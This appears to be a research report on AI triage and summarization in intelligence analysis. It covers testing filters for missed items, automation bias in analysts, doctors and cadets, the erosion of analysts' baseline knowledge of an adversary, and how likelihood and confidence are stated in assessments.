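Whoever reviews the discarded material also has to recognize the clue. In a lawsuit, the document request defines what is relevant, but a clerk checking discarded material for signs of an attack could read the sergeant's complaint and reject it again. The reviewer needs to know how the battalion normally behaves.

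### Who can run the tests

An analyst can write a second query without anyone's permission, and can read further down the ranking if the software shows the rest of the queue. Seeding the start of the chain or randomly sampling the discarded items usually requires help from whoever runs the system.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives American analysts some basis for asking about the assumptions built into their AI tools. Agencies have to audit their AI periodically and let personnel review and verify the results. They also have to test for unexpected changes in performance, record each model in a registry and tell users how to give feedback. But the directive does not mention recall or access to discarded items, and it lets each agency decide how often to test.

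The directive also does little to ensure that analysts hear about a new model. Agencies must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change only if it could seriously affect another agency's work or degrade a function assigned to the intelligence community. The notice goes to ODNI's chief AI officer, not to the people reading the output. Free public tools are mostly exempt from the directive if agencies use them unmodified, on the same terms as the public, and in line with existing law and policy.

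Some tests need approval, because personnel may use "malicious techniques" against an agency's AI only if the agency's chief AI officer has agreed in advance. Planting a document with hidden instructions probably counts as a malicious technique, but adding an ordinary recording to a copy of old traffic probably doesn't.

Buying a certified product instead may not be possible. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) reported that no recognized body certified document-review tools or the methods for checking them, even though lawyers had argued over these tools in court for years.

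The most practical arrangement is probably a small test team that can see the discards but doesn't build the filter, since developers have a reason to choose easy seeds. Analysts would write the seeds and read the samples. Reading 300 discarded calls a month at two minutes each would take ten hours, or two hours for each member of a team of five.

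## Evidence on automation bias among intelligence and imagery analysts

Testing the software shows what it misses, but not whether the analyst finds those items anyway. That depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that people may accept the machine's output even when other information contradicts it.

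### Errors of commission and omission

People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong output, as did the analyst who circulated a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo. They make errors of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an imagery analyst might overlook a missile launcher because the software drew boxes around a dozen nearby trucks but not the launcher.

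A deceiver can exploit both kinds of error. An analyst may accept an inflatable tank that the software marks as real (an error of commission) or overlook a real tank that a net hides from the software (an error of omission). The analyst can study the inflatable tank and notice something odd about it, but nothing on the screen draws attention to the tank under the net.

Trust learned from past accuracy makes both errors more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to check the next one. A patient deceiver could exploit this by leaving the software alone until the deception is needed.

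The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A heavy workload probably has a similar effect. According to Kahn and colleagues, American units using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 support staff. A team that small can recheck only a small part of the work.

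People often miss rare targets even when they search without software. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants look for objects in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Software can make targets rarer among the images it leaves unmarked. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a launcher and the software marks 45 of them. Only five of the other 955 images show a launcher, or about one in 190 instead of one in 20.

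Analysts may also worry about blame. People tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so an analyst may feel safer ignoring an object the AI didn't mark than risking a false alarm.

### What the analyst and the machine find together

Suppose, for illustration, that software finds 90% of targets and an analyst working alone finds 80%. If the analyst searches just as well for the targets the software missed, together they find:

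0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98

An analyst who relies on the software's marks might catch only 20% of its misses:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

The pair still does better than either would alone, so the agency may see no problem. Now suppose that an adversary learns how to hide from the software, which then finds only 30% of targets:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44

The pair now finds 44% of targets, although the analyst alone would have found 80%.

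| Targets the software finds | Pair, if the analyst catches 80% of its misses | Pair, if the analyst catches 20% of its misses | Analyst alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 80% |
| 75% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 86% | 44% | 80% |

An analyst who catches only 20% of the targets the software misses does better without it once the software's recall falls below 75%. The example assumes that the analyst accepts every correct mark and that the adversary's tricks fool only the software. It also assumes that the targets the software misses are no harder for a person to find than the rest, although a blurred or half-hidden launcher is often hard for both. If the missed targets are harder for people too, the analyst and software together would find less than 98% of all targets, even if the analyst searched completely independently.

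The share of the software's misses that the analyst catches matters most when the software fails, but few experiments have measured it.

### Imagery and intelligence analysts

The study closest to this problem, *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2015), tested 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts searched for targets in synthetic aperture radar images, which do not look like photographs and are difficult to interpret. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors. In half the trials, red boxes marked the objects that a simulated recognition program had identified as targets. The researchers told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects were real targets. For comparison, the analysts also searched mirror images without boxes.

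| Marked objects that were real targets | Targets found without boxes | Targets found with boxes | Distractors called targets without boxes | Distractors called targets with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

The analysts found more targets with the best version of the program but also raised more false alarms. With the worst version, they raised somewhat fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the targets they would otherwise have found. Setter and colleagues concluded that the program changed how readily analysts called something a target, but not how well they could tell targets from distractors.

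This could help an adversary who puts out decoys. Decoys reduce the share of marked objects that are real. Analysts who hear that the program has become unreliable may then start to overlook real targets. The experiment did not include decoys, though, and an agency might take a while to notice the drop in reliability.

The study tested only twelve analysts. They knew exactly how reliable the program was, which analysts in the field seldom do, and targets were common in the images. The published results combine marked and unmarked targets, so they do not show how many of the program's misses the analysts caught.

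Evidence from real intelligence work is mostly anecdotal. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) analysed 30 incidents in which American intelligence professionals gained or lost trust in an AI system. Two of the professionals described colleagues who had come to depend on the AI and could no longer recognize its mistakes. One said the specialists who were supposed to check it "aren't able to pick out errors".

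In another incident, analysts needed a month or longer to work out the correct answer. By then, other people had adopted the AI's number, and the analysts had to tell them to inform their bosses that it was wrong. Careful checking may therefore come too late to stop a wrong answer from spreading. A third participant could not tell whether an AI had missed something or a person had disregarded the AI's flag. An agency investigating a successful deception would need to know which had happened. But Dorton collected accounts of memorable changes in trust, so the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often analysts make either error.

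In *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency tried to imitate analysts' decisions with volunteers from the public. They played film executives who decided whether to produce films, with advice from an AI. Some practiced with advice in one format, such as "likely", then received it in another, such as "75 percent". Among volunteers whom Hood had led to think of themselves as nonexperts, those whose format changed accepted significantly more of the AI's recommendations. A new display might therefore make inexperienced analysts more compliant. However, the only right answers in the task were what most other people preferred, so accepting a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake.

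### Future officers and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a right or wrong recommendation attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either having finished "extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it.

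People with the least background in AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Agencies that give analysts a one-hour introduction to AI should perhaps check that it does not make them more prone to automation bias.

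Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after receiving a recommendation | 14% | 23% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Agreed minus disagreed that AI is more accurate than people | −7 points | +27 points |

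Kahn and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that cadets are less prone to bias, and suggest that military education may help. But the public group hardly did better than guessing in practice. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice, and changing an answer can correct a mistake. The cadets' greater skill could explain much of the difference between the groups.

The cadets were also more likely to be men (about 72%, compared with 43% of the public group), and the two surveys were three years apart, a period of rapid progress in AI. Both groups changed their answers most often when the adviser was a well-tested AI and least often when it was a human analyst still in training, although the differences among the 702 were not statistically significant. The design measures responses to explicit advice, so it does not measure errors of omission.

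### Radiologists and other doctors

Radiologists, like imagery analysts, search difficult images for rare and important objects, and some studies have tested what happens when their software fails to mark one. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Alberdi and colleagues had 20 specialists examine 60 sets of breast X-rays with computer marks and another 19 examine the same X-rays without them. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many that the software had handled wrongly. The specialists with computer marks found significantly fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

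This is the pattern in the calculation above. The researchers tested the second group later instead of assigning people to groups at random, so differences between the readers may explain part of the result. Unlike cancer, a deceiver who knew the software's weaknesses could deliberately exploit them, making such failures much more common.

Experience offers some protection against errors of commission, but not much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions from a fake AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures compare good advice with bad, so they overstate how much bad advice lowers accuracy compared with no advice.

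LLMs cause similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either correct LLM advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which did not prevent the drop in scores. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training made the drop smaller.

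An LLM could also influence analysts more subtly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. An analyst who drafts an assessment with an LLM might therefore adopt the opinions it suggests without deciding to accept a recommendation.

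### Distrust and underuse

Some analysts have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion because the ship's combat system had the correct information and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected it. For example, the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, though they may have misread the display rather than rejected what it showed.

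Scepticism about AI has been common in intelligence agencies. Wolfberg's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in the Intelligence Community* (2022) systematically reviewed the published concerns and proposed solutions. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reported that managers in American and Australian agencies had banned or severely limited generative AI. The managers worried about its technical limitations and the lack of clear rules, and some doubted that it would add much to expert analysts' work.

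This is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it may seem, because a manager who bans a tool with known faults may be right to do so, and a ban does not show how analysts would treat a correct output. The evidence is also somewhat out of date, since the CIA now plans to put AI coworkers into all of its analytic platforms.

Hood's experiments provide more direct evidence, since people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. Dorton's incidents suggest why some professionals are reluctant. In ten, trust depended on whether users or other experts had helped to develop the system, and in seven it depended on the people who had supplied or labelled its data. One participant complained that the analysts labelling data could not answer "I don't know". That is a reasonable objection, because the system is then trained on forced guesses as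 if they were correct labels.

Distrust can also make a pair worse than the analyst alone. Return to the software that finds 90% of targets, and suppose that the analyst searches independently but rejects a quarter of the correct marks. The pair then finds:

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.755

That is slightly worse than the 80% the analyst would find alone, because the marks have led the analyst to reject some real targets.

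Excessive trust is probably more common when the machine is usually right, checking is laborious, and the user knows little about the task. False alarms and doubts about who built the system encourage distrust. The same analyst may make both mistakes in one shift. After a morning of false alarms, he may dismiss an object the machine has correctly marked, yet still assume that unmarked images are empty. A deceiver could encourage both mistakes by using decoys to trigger false alarms while hiding the real equipment.

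### Which remedies have worked

Requiring a person to approve every output does little if that person approves without checking. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that merely placing a human in front of a machine creates a "false sense of security". More human control can even be harmful. During catapult launches from aircraft carriers, American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely. But engineers can test the launch computer under almost the same conditions every time, and nobody is trying to deceive it, whereas an intelligence filter faces an adversary who can change the conditions.

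The evidence that training helps is suggestive at best. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, changed their answers less often than the public did, but no one randomly assigned cadets to take or skip the lessons, so the lessons may not explain the difference. The finding about varying accuracy suggests that training should include machine failures, so that analysts learn to expect them. Agencies could train analysts on the seeded recordings described earlier, including some that the software is known to miss.

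Displaying uncertainty changes behaviour, but in the Israeli experiment it did not make analysts better at recognizing targets. Setter and colleagues suggest showing a separate confidence level for each object, which would let analysts accept high-confidence marks and examine low-confidence ones. This is sensible, but they did not test it. A deceiver could also build a decoy that the system marks with high confidence, and an unmarked object has no confidence level.

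*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about LLMs that look for security flaws in software, summarizes research showing that explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact sentence in an intercepted call could therefore help an analyst more than a paragraph about why the model flagged the call as important.

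In Hood's other experiments, participants counted features in images or documents with help from an AI. Some saw only the answer it recommended, while others saw the results of six algorithms, with statistical scores, and chose among them. Experienced professionals were more accurate with the fuller display. They were also more accurate, and disliked the AI less, when they could choose between the two displays, whichever one they chose. The fuller display gave people more answers to compare as well as more explanation, so either could have caused the improvement.

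Participants who saw the fuller display said they relied more on the AI, but they did not. Agencies should therefore be careful with surveys that ask analysts how much they depend on their tools.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer has better support. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance, as do other methods that make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that such methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an agency that lets analysts choose their interface may get a less effective one. The aircraft experiments can't show whether deciding first helps, because every participant did so.

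Most of this research concerns errors of commission. To prevent errors of omission, analysts have to search the images or calls before seeing which ones the software has marked, and this takes away much of the time the software saves. An agency could do this for a random tenth of the images. Comparing the analysts' finds with the hidden marks would show how many of the software's misses analysts catch when they search independently. To measure how many they catch with the marks visible, testers would need to include targets the software is known to miss. The difference would directly measure omission errors among the agency's own analysts.

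### Field data and tests with a deceiver

Agencies that record which outputs analysts open, accept and correct could already learn a lot about commission errors, but no such data are public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether analysts on a night shift during a crisis behave like the doctors and cadets in these experiments. The research is also scattered. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, reviewed work on trust in national-security software and found no agreed theory and no well-established experimental method.

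Tests with larger samples and dishonest participants are feasible. In *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance Paradigm*, Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 458 people to conditions in an experiment on automated help with an intelligence task. In *Task performance under deceptive conditions*, Biros, Hass and colleagues divided 108 people into teams of three for a military game with conflicting goals, and studied the effect of warnings that players might be deceptive. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) describes an American research programme that, between 2001 and 2006, combined people and automated tools to detect deception. The programme predates LLMs and current image-recognition software.

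It is unclear whether anyone has published a test in which a deceiver tries to defeat both a current AI system and the analyst using it. Setter and colleagues' experiment could be adapted for this. One team would study the recognition program, then hide targets and place decoys. Analysts would search the images with and without the program's marks. The testers would count marked and unmarked targets separately, and would not tell the analysts that the program's reliability had changed.

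## Loss of baseline knowledge of the adversary

Analysts can recognize an abnormal detail only if they know what is normal for the adversary, even when they check everything, including what the software doesn't mark. They build this baseline knowledge largely by reading reports that turn out not to matter, and triage removes most of those reports.

### What analysts know and how they learn it

The most basic part of a baseline is routine, such as which regiment exercises every March, how long it stays in the field and how it gets home. A baseline also includes the habits of individuals. British listeners in the Second World War learned to recognize some German radio operators by the rhythm of their Morse, so they could follow a unit after it changed its call sign. Official phrasing can be just as distinctive. If a ministry has "regretted" border incidents for ten years and now "condemns"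 one, it may be preparing the public for something.

Analysts also need to know what is usually present and absent. In June 1953 Soviet newspapers listed the leaders who had attended the opera and left out Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security police. Readers who knew the usual list noticed his absence, and in July Moscow announced his arrest. An unexpected presence can also be a clue, such as a large supply of blood at a supposed exercise.

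People who lack baseline knowledge of an adversary tend to fall back on their own habits of thought. The National Intelligence University (2023) describes a course for senior officers and officials in which American students applied their own linear sense of cause and effect to Russian, Chinese and Middle Eastern actors, and often misjudged them as a result.

The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) notes that analysts usually arrive trained in an academic subject and become experts on a region or a type of weapon over their careers. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and argue that AI systems must not interfere with how people gain such expertise. The CIA's OSIRIS platform shows why this may be difficult. Ewbank (2024) stresses that OSIRIS helps specialists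 make sense of open-source material and doesn't write analytic products. But until a few years ago, people did most of the work of making sense of that material, and some of them probably became specialists by reading what OSIRIS now summarizes.

### How triage distorts a baseline

Triage means that analysts read less ordinary material, and that what they do read is unrepresentative. Suppose an army's units held 100 exercises and drew live ammunition for five of them. An analyst who has read about 60 of the exercises, chosen at random, has almost certainly come across at least one that used live ammunition. An analyst who has read about only five, also chosen at random, has a 77% chance of having come across none, and may raise a false alarm the next time a unit draws live ammunition for an exercise.

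Now suppose that a filter looks for signs of an attack. It shows the analyst all five exercises with live ammunition and only 15 of the others, so the analyst comes to believe that units draw live ammunition in one exercise out of four. The army then announces another exercise. The analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that it is cover for an attack, in which case the units would certainly draw live ammunition. A report arrives that one unit has done so. With the true baseline, the chance of an attack becomes:

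(0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.51

With the distorted one, it becomes:

(0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 0.17

The second analyst has more reason to let the report pass, even though the filter found every case of live ammunition.

Baselines also go out of date. An analyst who has read only summaries for two years may remember the army as it was under its previous commanders.

An agency is unlikely to notice this loss. Analysts don't report abnormalities they fail to recognize, and large deceptions are too rare to measure how well analysts detect them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a general version of the problem, the "stock–formation gap", in which data on AI use show much more readily how people apply existing skills than whether they are forming new ones. In an intelligence agency, senior analysts who learned by reading raw reports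 could keep correcting the AI's mistakes for years, and the loss might become apparent only after they retired.

Two essays published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence help explain how this could happen unintentionally. Edmondson thinks pressure for speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. An analyst with an hour before a deadline sensibly reads the summary instead of the calls, but may make the same choice every day. Edmondson wants tradecraft to account for these selection effects and analysts to make their choice of posture explicit. That might mean recording whether they read the sources or answered from a summary.

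Martin describes intelligence as delegation, which suggests another explanation. Policymakers delegate their reading to analysts, and analysts who in turn delegate theirs to software may eventually know too little to supervise the software.

New analysts are probably the most exposed to this loss. They learn partly by asking senior colleagues questions and defending their drafts, and they may do less of both if a model answers the questions and tidies the prose. The model may also lead them towards the most common interpretation, which is often the one a deceiver wants them to reach.

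### Evidence from colonoscopy

Philip Baxter, who teaches intelligence analysis at James Madison University, predicts in an essay for Centrum Balticum that AI tools will erode analysts' rigor. He mentions early research but names no study. The closest measurements of such an effect come from medicine, where endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected growths on their screens.

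*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The date determined whether the software was on, so they still did some examinations unaided. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

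The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025). But the study compared two periods and was not a randomized experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or a change in patients could also explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), still warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

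A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
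|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software. They appeared to keep part of this gain in the last phase, but most of the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

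Both studies could be right. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and doctors who become less attentive may mainly miss small growths. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination in Poland hardly changed, which fits this explanation, but they were too rare to confirm it. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also imprecise, as it is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

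These results apply only loosely to analysts. Endoscopists still see the whole bowel while the software is on, whereas triage keeps analysts from seeing most reports. Laboratory tests tell doctors whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but analysts may wait years to learn whether a suspicion was right. The bowel's appearance also changes much less than an adversary's habits. These differences suggest that analysts could lose more than doctors do, but they aren't enough to estimate the loss.

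### Evidence from puzzles and programming

Analysts also have to reason about what they notice, and an experiment with logic puzzles comes closer to testing that skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. Since participants chose whether to ask, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

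*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records more strongly showed a pattern the researchers associate with AI use generally improved more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. The researchers suggest that qualifying for competitions without AI separates people who use it to support their practice from those who use it instead of practising. Two programmers can therefore produce the same AI-assisted work and differ greatly in skill, and the same is probably true of two analysts who edit the same machine summary.

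Puzzles and programming contests test general skills, but a baseline is knowledge of a particular adversary. An analyst could keep excellent reasoning skills and still not know that a certain brigade always takes its field kitchen on exercises.

### When experience misleads

Long experience can make analysts worse at recognizing deception. Israel's senior analysts had seen Egypt mobilize repeatedly in 1973 and had come to regard harmless mobilization as the baseline. On 1 and 3 October, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence section of Israel's Southern Command, wrote that Egypt's latest exercise might be cover for a war. His superior did not pass the warnings on.

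War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* treats bias as an inherent weakness of intuition and argues for formal analytic standards to counter it. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks experience is enough. But Siman-Tov had studied the Egyptian activity closely, so his case doesn't show that analysts can do without close study. His superiors went wrong mostly because of what they believed Egypt's leaders intended. An analyst who stops reading raw reports can still hold such a belief but no longer know the details that might contradict it.

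Agencies were also losing expertise before LLMs arrived. Military officers usually change posts every few years, and civilian specialists leave. Yaphe argues that the American intelligence profession's approach to analytic writing makes it harder to recruit and keep subject experts. Analysts also couldn't go back to reading everything because, as Weinbaum and Shanahan observed, the volume of data already overwhelms older methods.

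Software can preserve some of this knowledge better than people can. It can plot a headquarters' daily radio messages over ten years, or list every exercise in which a unit drew live ammunition, and a new analyst can study the results on the first day. *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) reports that American agencies already used simple machine learning to spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. CSIS's *The Analytic Edge* predicted that, with enough investment, analysts in 2030 would have almost continual awareness of what they were watching.

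Software may also save knowledge that used to disappear. Finished reports usually leave out the explanations and source biases an analyst considered, and practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief want AI tools to keep these in a searchable log. Software developers seem to be doing something similar. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, who described learning new skills with AI and writing down knowledge they had previously kept in their heads so that the AI could use it. The survey relied on the developers' own accounts and did not test their skills.

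A stored baseline contains only what someone chose to record. If nobody recorded whether battalions took their ammunition, a database of troop movements can't show that leaving it behind is unusual. An adversary can also shift a stored baseline gradually, as Egypt shifted what Israeli analysts considered normal.

### Ways to preserve expertise

Exercises without the tool have the most support, but mainly as a way to measure skill. The puzzle experiment and the Norwegian trial both relied on such tests. An agency could give analysts a week of old, unfiltered traffic containing known clues twice a year and see whether they find fewer over time. Occasional exercises may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations unaided after the software arrived, so if AI did cause their decline, that much practice did not prevent it.

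Protected time to read raw reporting is a recommendation based on how analysts learn, and none of the studies above tested it. The reports should be a random sample, because reading further down a ranked queue would reproduce much of the distortion. Analysts who already read 300 rejected calls a month to check the filter could use the same ten hours to maintain their baseline knowledge of the adversary. A manager would have to protect those hours, since analysts with a deadline will be tempted to skip reading that seems unimportant.

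Written baselines with dated predictions would make gaps in an analyst's knowledge easier to see. An analyst might write that a brigade will return to barracks by 20 June and leave its fuel trucks at the border. If the prediction fails, either the adversary has changed its behaviour or the analyst's baseline is wrong. But a team that makes 20 predictions a month would need about eight months to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, because it would need about 80 predictions from before the fall and 80 from after it.

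Accurate predictions can also create false confidence. An Israeli analyst who predicted in 1973 that Egypt's forces would stand down would have been right repeatedly before the attack. Predictions should therefore include details that would differ if an exercise were cover for an attack, such as whether units draw live ammunition. An agency also has to guard its written baselines, because an adversary who stole them would learn what the agency's analysts regard as normal.

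The evidence does not clearly support requiring new analysts to serve an apprenticeship without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of their later examinations. The puzzle experiment suggests that help is more harmful when it replaces a learner's own reasoning. As a reasonable compromise, new analysts could read a sample of reports and write down what they think before opening the summary, then go through both with a senior colleague.

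A 2011 report from the National Academies found that behavioural and social science had only weakly influenced the agencies' efforts to improve, including their training. An agency could improve on this by randomly assigning some new analysts to start with raw reports and others with summaries. After a year, it could give both groups the same unfamiliar traffic and compare how well they notice what is out of place.

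## Stating confidence when machines have filtered or summarized the evidence

An analyst who knows that software has removed most of the traffic still has to write a judgment for someone who doesn't know. Analysts usually state how likely an event is and their analytic confidence, meaning how well founded that estimate is. Lost or duplicated evidence should lower analytic confidence, but readers often misunderstand the term.

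### Likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) explains the difference between probability and confidence with a shuffled pack of cards. The chance of drawing a black card is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but both estimates are equally well founded. Conversely, one analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election after a rigorous study, while another may give the same figure because she knows nothing about the race.

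In 2007, Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, briefed President Bush about a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgment only with low confidence because the CIA had not found the programme's other parts, such as a fuel reprocessing plant. Bush decided not to strike. The low confidence came from what analysts had looked for and not found, and that kind of evidence is especially unreliable when a faulty filter may have removed relevant reports.

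Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the terms American intelligence analysts use to express likelihood. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post the British government created after a review of its intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

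| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
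| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The scales don't match exactly. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London.

ICD 203 does not define levels of confidence. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme gave the usual American meanings:

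- High confidence means that the information is good, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that analysts have serious doubts about the sources.

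British analysts use a separate framework, the Analytical Confidence Rating, which describes how sound and stable an assessment is.

ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. For example, a reader could take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that the attack is very unlikely.

### How readers confuse the two

Stating probability and confidence in separate sentences may not be enough to keep readers from confusing them. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran one experiment with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and another with 624. Lower confidence should widen the range of probabilities that a reader considers plausible, for example from 55–65% to 45–75%, without moving its midpoint. In the experiments, confidence terms moved people's estimates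 more than they changed the width of the range. Experts and nonexperts both made this mistake.

Numeric ranges help readers understand statements of likelihood but don't seem to help with statements of confidence. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people understood assessments with numeric ranges, with or without words, better than assessments with words alone. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, found that a table of terms and ranges improved readers' interpretation of probability phrases but not of confidence levels.

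The confidence levels themselves may be part of the problem. According to the National Intelligence University, American agencies define and use them differently, and the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest dividing confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people could disagree, and how much the estimate might change with more information.

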